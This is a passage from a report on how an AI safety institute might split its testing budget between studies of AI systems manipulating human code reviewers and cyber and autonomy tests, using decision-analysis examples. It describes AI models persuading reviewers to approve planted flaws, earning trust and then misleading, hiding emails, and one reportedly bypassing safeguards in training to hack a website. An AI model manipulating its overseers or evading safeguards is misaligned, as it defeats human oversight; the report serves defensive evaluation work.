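Companies already test one defence against manipulation on their own staff. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a year of simulated phishing emails with immediate feedback. Employees' susceptibility fell by 52% within six to eight months, although the researchers couldn't rule out other causes. New employees were less than a tenth of the workforce during hiring periods but accounted for about a quarter of the successful phishing attempts. A company with little money for training could start with its newest reviewers.

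### Why testing a defence can be worth more than measuring the threat

Measuring the threat can show that reviewers are easy to manipulate, but not whether spending money to protect them would help. If no affordable defence works, an institute should spend less on protecting reviewers, even when the threat is serious, and more on technical limits that don't rely on their judgement.

The earlier example with two plans, in which all the numbers are invented, can show when each kind of study is worth more. Suppose training and second approvals have only an even chance of working. If they fail, the manipulation-heavy plan is worth 2 units regardless of manipulability. If they work, it is worth 10 units when manipulability is high and 2 when it is low, as before. The hard-power-heavy plan is still worth 4 units when manipulability is high and 7 when it is low. The table shows the value of learning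 each fact with certainty for an institute that starts with a 0.3 probability of high manipulability and for one that starts with 0.8.

| What the institute learns | Starts at 0.3 | Starts at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| How easily people can be manipulated | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Whether the defences work | 0 | 1.3 |
| Both | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The institute that starts at 0.3 gets nothing from a defence trial alone, because it would choose hard power even if the defences worked. The worried institute gets more from the defence trial than from measuring the threat. In this example, the defence trial becomes the better choice above a probability of about 0.71.

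Learning both facts is worth more to the less worried institute than the sum of what each is worth alone. A trial that compares reviewers under three conditions (no AI messages, AI messages, and AI messages plus a defence) provides evidence on both.

### Ethical limits

The six studies share some ethical problems. Researchers must not cause participants real harm, a rule Akbulut and colleagues followed, so no ethical experiment can show directly whether an AI system could persuade someone to do something disastrous.

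Deception is easier to justify if people agree to it in advance. Jones and colleagues warned participants in the consent form that the study involved some deception, and promised a full explanation afterwards. The University of Zurich researchers who ran AI accounts on Reddit asked nobody's permission, and told the moderators only after the experiment had ended. Jaidka and Ahmed report that Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", the principal investigator received a formal warning, and the first version of the paper was withdrawn.

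Explaining the manipulation to participants afterwards doesn't always undo its effect. In the e-book experiment, participants could swap their book for $1. After they learned that the chatbot had promoted certain books, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points, but most of those who had kept a book still did. Studies of costly actions and long relationships should therefore include a later check on participants and a rule for stopping early if people are being hurt.

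Consent is also less free when an employer asks for it. Staff need to be able to refuse without their manager finding out, even though refusals make the sample less representative.

### A ranking

The ranking below is an inference from the evidence, and none of the cited studies proposes it. The chances and sizes are rough guesses for an AI developer that relies on human reviewers and initially puts the probability of high manipulability near 0.3. "Chance" is the probability that the result would change the plan, and "size" is the share of the defence budget that would then move. Their product is the expected shift.

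| Rank | Study | Chance of a change | Size | Expected shift | Main payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reviewers with planted flaws | 35% | 20% | 7.0 points | $92,000 |
| 2 | Trials of defences | 40% | 15% | 6.0 points | $92,000 more |
| 3 | Costly requests | 20% | 20% | 4.0 points | $112,000 |
| 4 | Months with an assistant | 20% | 20% | 4.0 points | $390,000 |
| 5 | Models trained to persuade | 15% | 10% | 1.5 points | £27,000 plus training and security |
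| 6 | Voice and video | 5% | 5% | 0.25 points | £11,000 |
| – | Another opinion survey | 1% | 5% | 0.05 points | £4,000 |

The planted-flaw study comes first because it measures the people and decisions the developer cares about, and hardly anyone has done it. Defence trials are more likely to change something, since they test several defences and any of them could succeed or fail. But the change would often be smaller, such as replacing a training course with a second approval, and the 40% chance applies only if the first study has already found a large rise.

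The study of costly requests could reveal a severe danger, but its simulated setting makes any result easier to dismiss. The long study could redirect as much money, at over three times the cost. Training a persuader would mostly affect plans for future models. But if effects level off, the other studies' results would stay useful for longer, so an institute planning five years ahead might rank the training study higher.

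Cost could also change the order of the studies in the lower half of the ranking. A developer with $100,000 left could not afford the long study but could run the voice study instead. All these studies also take months of staff time, which is a reason against running cheap ones that would probably change nothing.

A critic could reasonably put the long study first, because the most worrying AI system is one that earns a reviewer's trust over a year and then misleads them once. Testing reviewers for an afternoon with an unfamiliar system might badly underestimate that danger. If so, a reassuring result from the planted-flaw study would lead funders to misdirect money.

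Jones and colleagues' results weaken this argument. Reliance on the AI tended to be high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes, which suggests that trust doesn't need months to build. But most of their evidence comes from a handful of short conversations about quiz questions, which are very different from a year of shared work.

The planted-flaw study could recruit some reviewers who have used the assistant for a year and some who are new to it, as an inexpensive early check on whether long use makes people easier to persuade. If the experienced users were much easier to persuade, the long study should come next. Reviewers wouldn't be randomly assigned to the two groups, though, and people who trusted the assistant from the beginning may be the ones who kept using it.

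## How should a testing budget be split while the question is open?

Even the planted-flaw study at the top of that ranking would take months, and new models keep arriving in the meantime, so an institute has to divide its testing budget before it knows how easily its reviewers can be manipulated. As a basic rule, the last pound spent on each kind of test should improve decisions by the same expected amount. If another £1,000 of persuasion testing would help more than the last £1,000 of cyber testing did, the institute should move £1,000 to persuasion testing, and repeat this until the gains are equal.

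### Dividing £1 million

Suppose an institute has £1 million a year for tests, and that spending *x* (in £ million) on one kind of test is worth

$$V\left(1 - e^{-x/c}\right)$$

units of better decisions. *V* is what unlimited testing of that kind would be worth, and *c* sets how quickly the returns fall. By the time the institute has spent *c*, it has 63% of *V*. For persuasion, let *V* be 8 and *c* be 0.2. For cyber and autonomy tests together, let *V* be 20 and *c* be 0.5. All the numbers in this example and its variations are invented.

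The value of the next pound is the slope of this curve, (*V*/*c*)e^(−*x*/*c*). Both slopes start at 40 units per £ million, so they are equal when

$$\frac{x}{0.2} = \frac{1-x}{0.5}$$

which gives *x* = 2/7. The institute should spend about £286,000 on persuasion and £714,000 on cyber and autonomy. Another £1,000 on either would then add just under 0.01 units.

This split is worth 21.3 units, compared with 20.0 for an even split and 17.3 if all the money goes to cyber and autonomy. But any persuasion budget between £200,000 and £400,000 gives a total within 2% of the best, so refining the exact share would gain the institute very little, and larger changes in the assumptions matter more.

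| Assumption | Best persuasion budget |
|---|---|
| Original example | £286,000 |
| Managers are half as likely to act on persuasion results (*V* = 4) | £187,000 |
| Persuasion studies cost twice as much (*c* = 0.4) | £290,000 |
| Cyber and autonomy tests are worth half as much (*V* = 10) | £385,000 |
| Managers almost never act on persuasion results (*V* below about 1.1) | Nothing |

When managers are half as likely to act, the budget for persuasion tests falls by only a third, because the first persuasion tests are still worth more than the last cyber tests. Doubling the cost of the studies hardly changes the budget, because each pound buys less testing but the institute also has more left to learn.

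The right split also depends on the size of the budget. If *V* is 4 for persuasion, the first £347,000 of any budget should all go to cyber and autonomy. A small institute could therefore be right to spend nothing on persuasion while a larger one with the same beliefs spends a fifth of its budget on it.

The formula also assumes that the first pound is the most useful, which is wrong for a human study that needs ethics approval and realistic flawed code before it can produce any result. If the first £100,000 goes on preparation, the best persuasion budget rises to £357,000. If preparation costs more than about £327,000, the best persuasion budget is zero. The institute should therefore either pay for a proper study or leave the question to someone else. Gekker and colleagues describe a similar trade-off within a set of tests, where one excellent test rarely supports a conclusion and many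 poor ones usually don't either.

In practice an institute won't have smooth curves, but it can list possible studies, estimate the EVSI of each, and fund those that give the most value per pound until the money runs out. Srivastava (2026), in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, proposes much the same rule for companies deciding whether to try out an AI product, except that a company may fund a trial that costs more than its EVSI if there is another good reason to. Srivastava also points out that a trial in which an AI system runs without affecting customers can reveal the system's errors but not its commercial value, so the trial has zero EVSI for commercial value. A survey of the public likewise has zero EVSI for a decision about reviewers.

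### Choosing without probabilities

An institute that doesn't trust its own estimates enough to use this rule can use minimax regret, which doesn't need probabilities. For each plan and each possible state of the world, the institute works out the regret, which is how far the plan falls short of the best plan for that state. It then picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest. The table shows the regrets for the earlier example with a mixed plan.

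| Plan | Regret if manipulability is high | Regret if manipulability is low | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation-heavy | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Mixed | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Hard-power-heavy | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The mixed plan is much better. The same method can be used to split the £1 million. If the institute doesn't know whether *V* for persuasion is 8 or zero, spending about £140,000 on persuasion keeps the shortfall below 0.9 units in both cases.

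Minimax regret ignores probabilities, which is also its flaw. An institute that puts the probability of high manipulability at 0.05 would expect 6.85 units from the hard-power-heavy plan and 6.1 from the mixed one, but would still choose the mixed plan if it used minimax regret.

The choice can also depend on plans that nobody would adopt. Suppose someone proposes a crash programme for reviewers worth 14 units if manipulability is high and nothing if it is low. Its worst regret is 7, so the institute rejects it. But because 14 is now the best result when manipulability is high, the mixed plan's worst regret rises to 6, while the manipulation-heavy plan's stays at 5. The institute would switch from the mixed plan to the manipulation-heavy one because of a proposal it had turned down. Minimax regret helps find a plan that can't go badly wrong, but whoever lists the options has a lot of influence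 over the answer.

### Starting small

Staged spending begins with a small study and continues only if another result could still change the choice. Suppose the institute in the original two-plan example can buy tests that are right 80% of the time and cost 0.2 units each. After a negative first result, the probability of high manipulability is 0.10. A positive second result would raise it to 0.30, still below the switching point, so the institute stops. After a positive first result, the probability is 0.63. A negative second result would reverse the choice, so the institute buys the second test.

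Buying one test first and then deciding whether to buy the second gives the full value of having both, 1.01 units, but requires the second test only 38% of the time. After costs, this approach is worth 0.74 units, compared with 0.61 for buying both tests at the start and 0.54 for buying just one.

In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) make the best published case for staged testing of AI models. Several of them work at the EU's AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity. EU law requires the burden a regulator imposes to be proportionate to its purpose, so they ask when a regulator may demand an expensive test. They suggest starting with cheap tests, such as multiple-choice questions, and moving to more demanding ones if the results are inconclusive, the model gets nearly everything right, or there are signs of higher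 risk.

Their example is a model that might find and exploit unknown flaws in public software. The cheapest of three tests, HonestCyberEval, gives the model the section of code that contains the flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in the real world, but success is only a weak sign of danger. If a model succeeds, a regulator could then require BountyBench, which is closer to the conditions security experts work in, or CyberGym, which covers many more flaws and appears to cost the most.

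Persuasion has no automated test that works like this. A model that uses few manipulative tactics can be as persuasive as one that uses many, so a low count doesn't rule out danger. The nearest equivalent is an easy test on people, such as a conversation about policy with paid volunteers who have nothing to lose. Leading models have already succeeded at that kind of test. By the logic of Mougan and colleagues, the next test should be harder, which supports testing with professional reviewers instead of repeating the volunteer experiment for every model.

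Testing in stages can lead an institute to stop too early. In the two-plan example, manipulability is high in about one in ten of the cases where the first test is negative. A small pilot increases this risk. Suppose an AI system's arguments raise approvals of flawed changes from 40% to 50%, and the institute has ten reviewers per group each judge ten flawed changes. After accounting for the similarity between decisions by the same reviewer, there is about a 16% chance that the pilot shows no rise.

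Low-budget cyber tests can also understate risk. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's warning that the most informative tests may be expensive.

*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) extends staged testing by deciding after each trial what to test next. Its method combines how serious a failure would be with how often failures have appeared so far, and helps most when the budget is tight. But the paper warns that a scenario with few trials has not been shown to be safe. If an institute stops studying reviewers after one reassuring pilot, it should record that the risk to them remains largely untested.

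### Keeping a minimum for neglected questions

A fixed floor reserves part of the budget for a question even when current estimates favour spending nothing on it, which protects the institute from its own overconfidence. Suppose the director in the £1 million example thinks persuasion tests are worthless, but a rule reserves £100,000 for them. The floor loses 0.6 units if the director is right and gains 2.5 units if *V* is really 8, so it is worth having if the chance that the director is wrong is more than about 19%.

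However, a floor guarantees only that the institute spends the money. A team that must use up £100,000 every year may run another opinion survey because it is easy to finish by the deadline. Letting the team carry money over to a second year would help, since £200,000 could pay for a study of reviewers. The institute should also drop the floor once good studies have answered the question.

The floor is most useful for dangers that rarely make the news, because public budgets respond to visible incidents. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for AISI. According to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, concerns about AI safety had grown in the preceding months after security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models. In September, news also emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training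 and hacked an Australian government health statistics website. An AI system talking a reviewer into a bad approval is unlikely to make the news, so public pressure probably won't correct a persuasion budget that is too small.

### What experts say and what governments spend

An institute with no estimates of its own might look to expert opinion. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to rate the importance and tractability of 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security. A high importance rating meant that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. A high tractability rating meant that another $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress.

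| Area | Importance (out of 5) | Tractability (out of 5) | Raters | Rank among 76 areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4 | 3rd |
| Cyber evaluations | 4.50 | 4.25 | 4 | 5th |

The survey had 53 respondents, about a tenth of those invited, and they rated only areas they knew. Four people rated each of these two areas. The gap in importance is one point from one rater, so it is no evidence of which kind of test deserves more money. The first area also combines persuasion with three other subjects, so a rater who cared only about scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own aims) would have given it the same high score.

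The respondents were mostly computer scientists, and the survey left out research on social factors, so it may have missed people who would know how to run a study of reviewers, though some respondents recommended borrowing methods from experimental psychology. The ratings were collected by March 2025, when AI agents were much less capable than they are now. At most, the ratings suggest that a few specialists thought both kinds of test were worth funding.

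Government budgets rarely show how much goes to each kind of test. The UK's science and technology department, DSIT (2025), gave AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year after that until 2029/30, but did not divide the money by risk. The $92,000 in pay for the planted-flaw study would be roughly 0.1% of one year of that budget. For an institute of this size, finding reviewers and staff to run the study would probably be harder than paying for it. The equivalent American agency gets $10 million a year, according to *AI oversight*, an opinion piece in Mint.

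AISI lists human influence among its main risk areas, along with cyber misuse and autonomous systems, but doesn't publish how many staff work on each. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, says only that many people there are looking at each of its concerns (The Star, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). In spring 2026, AISI published cyber test results for a new model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while its human influence team published a general paper on how the wording of a question affects flattery. This is consistent with AISI testing the cyber ability of new models as they arrive and studying persuasion as a longer research project, but two publications are too few to show how it divides its staff.

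The British budget of October 2026 is more specific about defences. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) lists £165 million for biosecurity, £120 million for AISI, £70 million for a centre that tracks software vulnerabilities and £60 million for a national cyber shield. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) adds £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents. None of this money is reserved for work on manipulation, although AISI can spend some of its share on it.

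The EU's tender is the clearest published division of testing money. By SamuelK's figures, it gave manipulation 24% of the combined budget for manipulation, cyber offence and loss of control. That is between the 19% and 29% in the £1 million example, but those numbers are invented, so the match doesn't show that the EU chose well. The tender does show that a public body can give persuasion a substantial share without neglecting cyber tests.

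### A workable programme

An institute could combine these rules by starting with a split in which an extra pound would be equally valuable in each area, running the human studies in stages, and keeping a modest minimum in case its estimates are wrong. The amounts below are illustrative, for an institute that relies on human reviewers and has £1 million a year.

| Part of the programme | When | Amount |
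|---|---|---|
| Cyber and autonomy tests, including new tasks | Every major model | £700,000 |
| Automated persuasion screens | The same models | £30,000 |
| Human study | Once a year | £170,000 |
| Reserve for an early repeat | After a trigger | £100,000 |

Cyber and autonomy tests are run on every major model because their results go out of date within months and immediately affect release and security decisions. Much of the £700,000 would pay experts to replace saturated tasks.

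The persuasion screens would run on the same models, using the same tasks each time. Two suitable tasks already exist. One checks whether a model agrees to argue that a user should hand over control of a computer system, and the other checks whether it buries emails that its instructions give it a reason to hide. If a model's results differed sharply from the previous version's, that would be a reason to test it on people.

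The first human study would be the one with planted flaws. If the AI system's arguments raised approvals of flawed changes by more than ten percentage points, the next year's study would test defences. If the arguments made little difference, the institute could instead study requests that require a sacrifice, or reviewers who have used the same assistant for a long time. The institute would decide before each study how to respond to each possible result.

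A year is a long time between AI tests. Under Srivastava's prototype policy for companies, tests of a safeguard no longer count after 180 days. An annual human study is defensible because persuasion results have gone out of date slowly so far, but only if the institute repeats the study early when something important changes. Five kinds of change should trigger a repeat.

- A new modality, such as a model that starts speaking to staff on the phone. Gekker and colleagues expect different kinds of input and output to need separate tests, at least to some extent.
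- Long-term memory. Personal facts added little in one-off conversations, but an assistant that remembers a reviewer's objections for months might learn which arguments work on that person.
- Training for persuasion, or training that heavily rewards users' approval. Further training made one version of GPT-4o much more persuasive than another of apparently the same size. Outsiders may not be able to detect such training, so the institute should ask developers to report it.
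- An incident in which an AI system talks someone into a harmful action, or makes repeated attempts to pressure staff. The European Commission asked its contractors for regular briefings on new models, techniques and incidents, and an institute could use a similar service to notice triggers.
- More authority for the AI system, or more work for each reviewer.

Srivastava gives an invented example of the last trigger. A company's AI system handles refunds, 1% of its actions are unsafe, and each unsafe action that gets through costs $200. The company accepts losses of up to $300,000 a year. At 300 cases a day, it would lose $219,000 a year even with no checks. At 1,644 cases a day, it would have to catch 75% of the unsafe actions, but its staff can check only 600 cases a day and spot 85% of the problems in them, so they would catch just 31%. The safeguard is no longer adequate, even though the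 reviewers are as good as before. A study of manipulability done at a relaxed pace could likewise go out of date when a company doubles its reviewers' workload.

An early repeat can be smaller than the annual study. The smaller planted-flaw design, with 38 reviewers and $23,000 in pay, can detect a 20-point rise, so the reserve could cover several repeats in a year, including staff time. If nothing triggers a repeat, the money can go towards a larger human study the next year.

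### Assumptions that would overturn it

If managers would ignore a bad persuasion result, the £270,000 for the human study and the reserve would be wasted. The institute should first get an agreement on what it would do in response to each result, and move the money to cyber and autonomy testing if it can't.

It also assumes that persuasion changes slowly between models. The institute can check this by including an old reference model in each human study. If new models turn out to be several points more persuasive every few months, an annual study isn't frequent enough, and the institute should run a human study on every major model, even if that means fewer cyber tests.

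The case for spending £700,000 on cyber and autonomy tests depends on their finding something that nobody else has published. If AISI or a developer tests the same models thoroughly and shares the results, most of the institute's own tests would be repeats. In the example, halving the value of the cyber and autonomy tests raised the best persuasion budget from £286,000 to £385,000. The best persuasion budget would fall if another institute ran a good study of reviewers first.

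The automated screens have to catch any large rise in a model's influence. If a human study finds one that they missed, the institute should stop using the screens as a trigger and spend the £30,000 on more reviewers.

Finally, the formula adds the value of persuasion tests to the value of cyber tests, as if each informed a separate decision. When an attack needs both technical skill and a deceived employee, neither test alone shows how likely the attack is to succeed. For such attacks, the institute would do better to fund a joint exercise from both budgets, in which a model must get past a reviewer and then use the access it gains.
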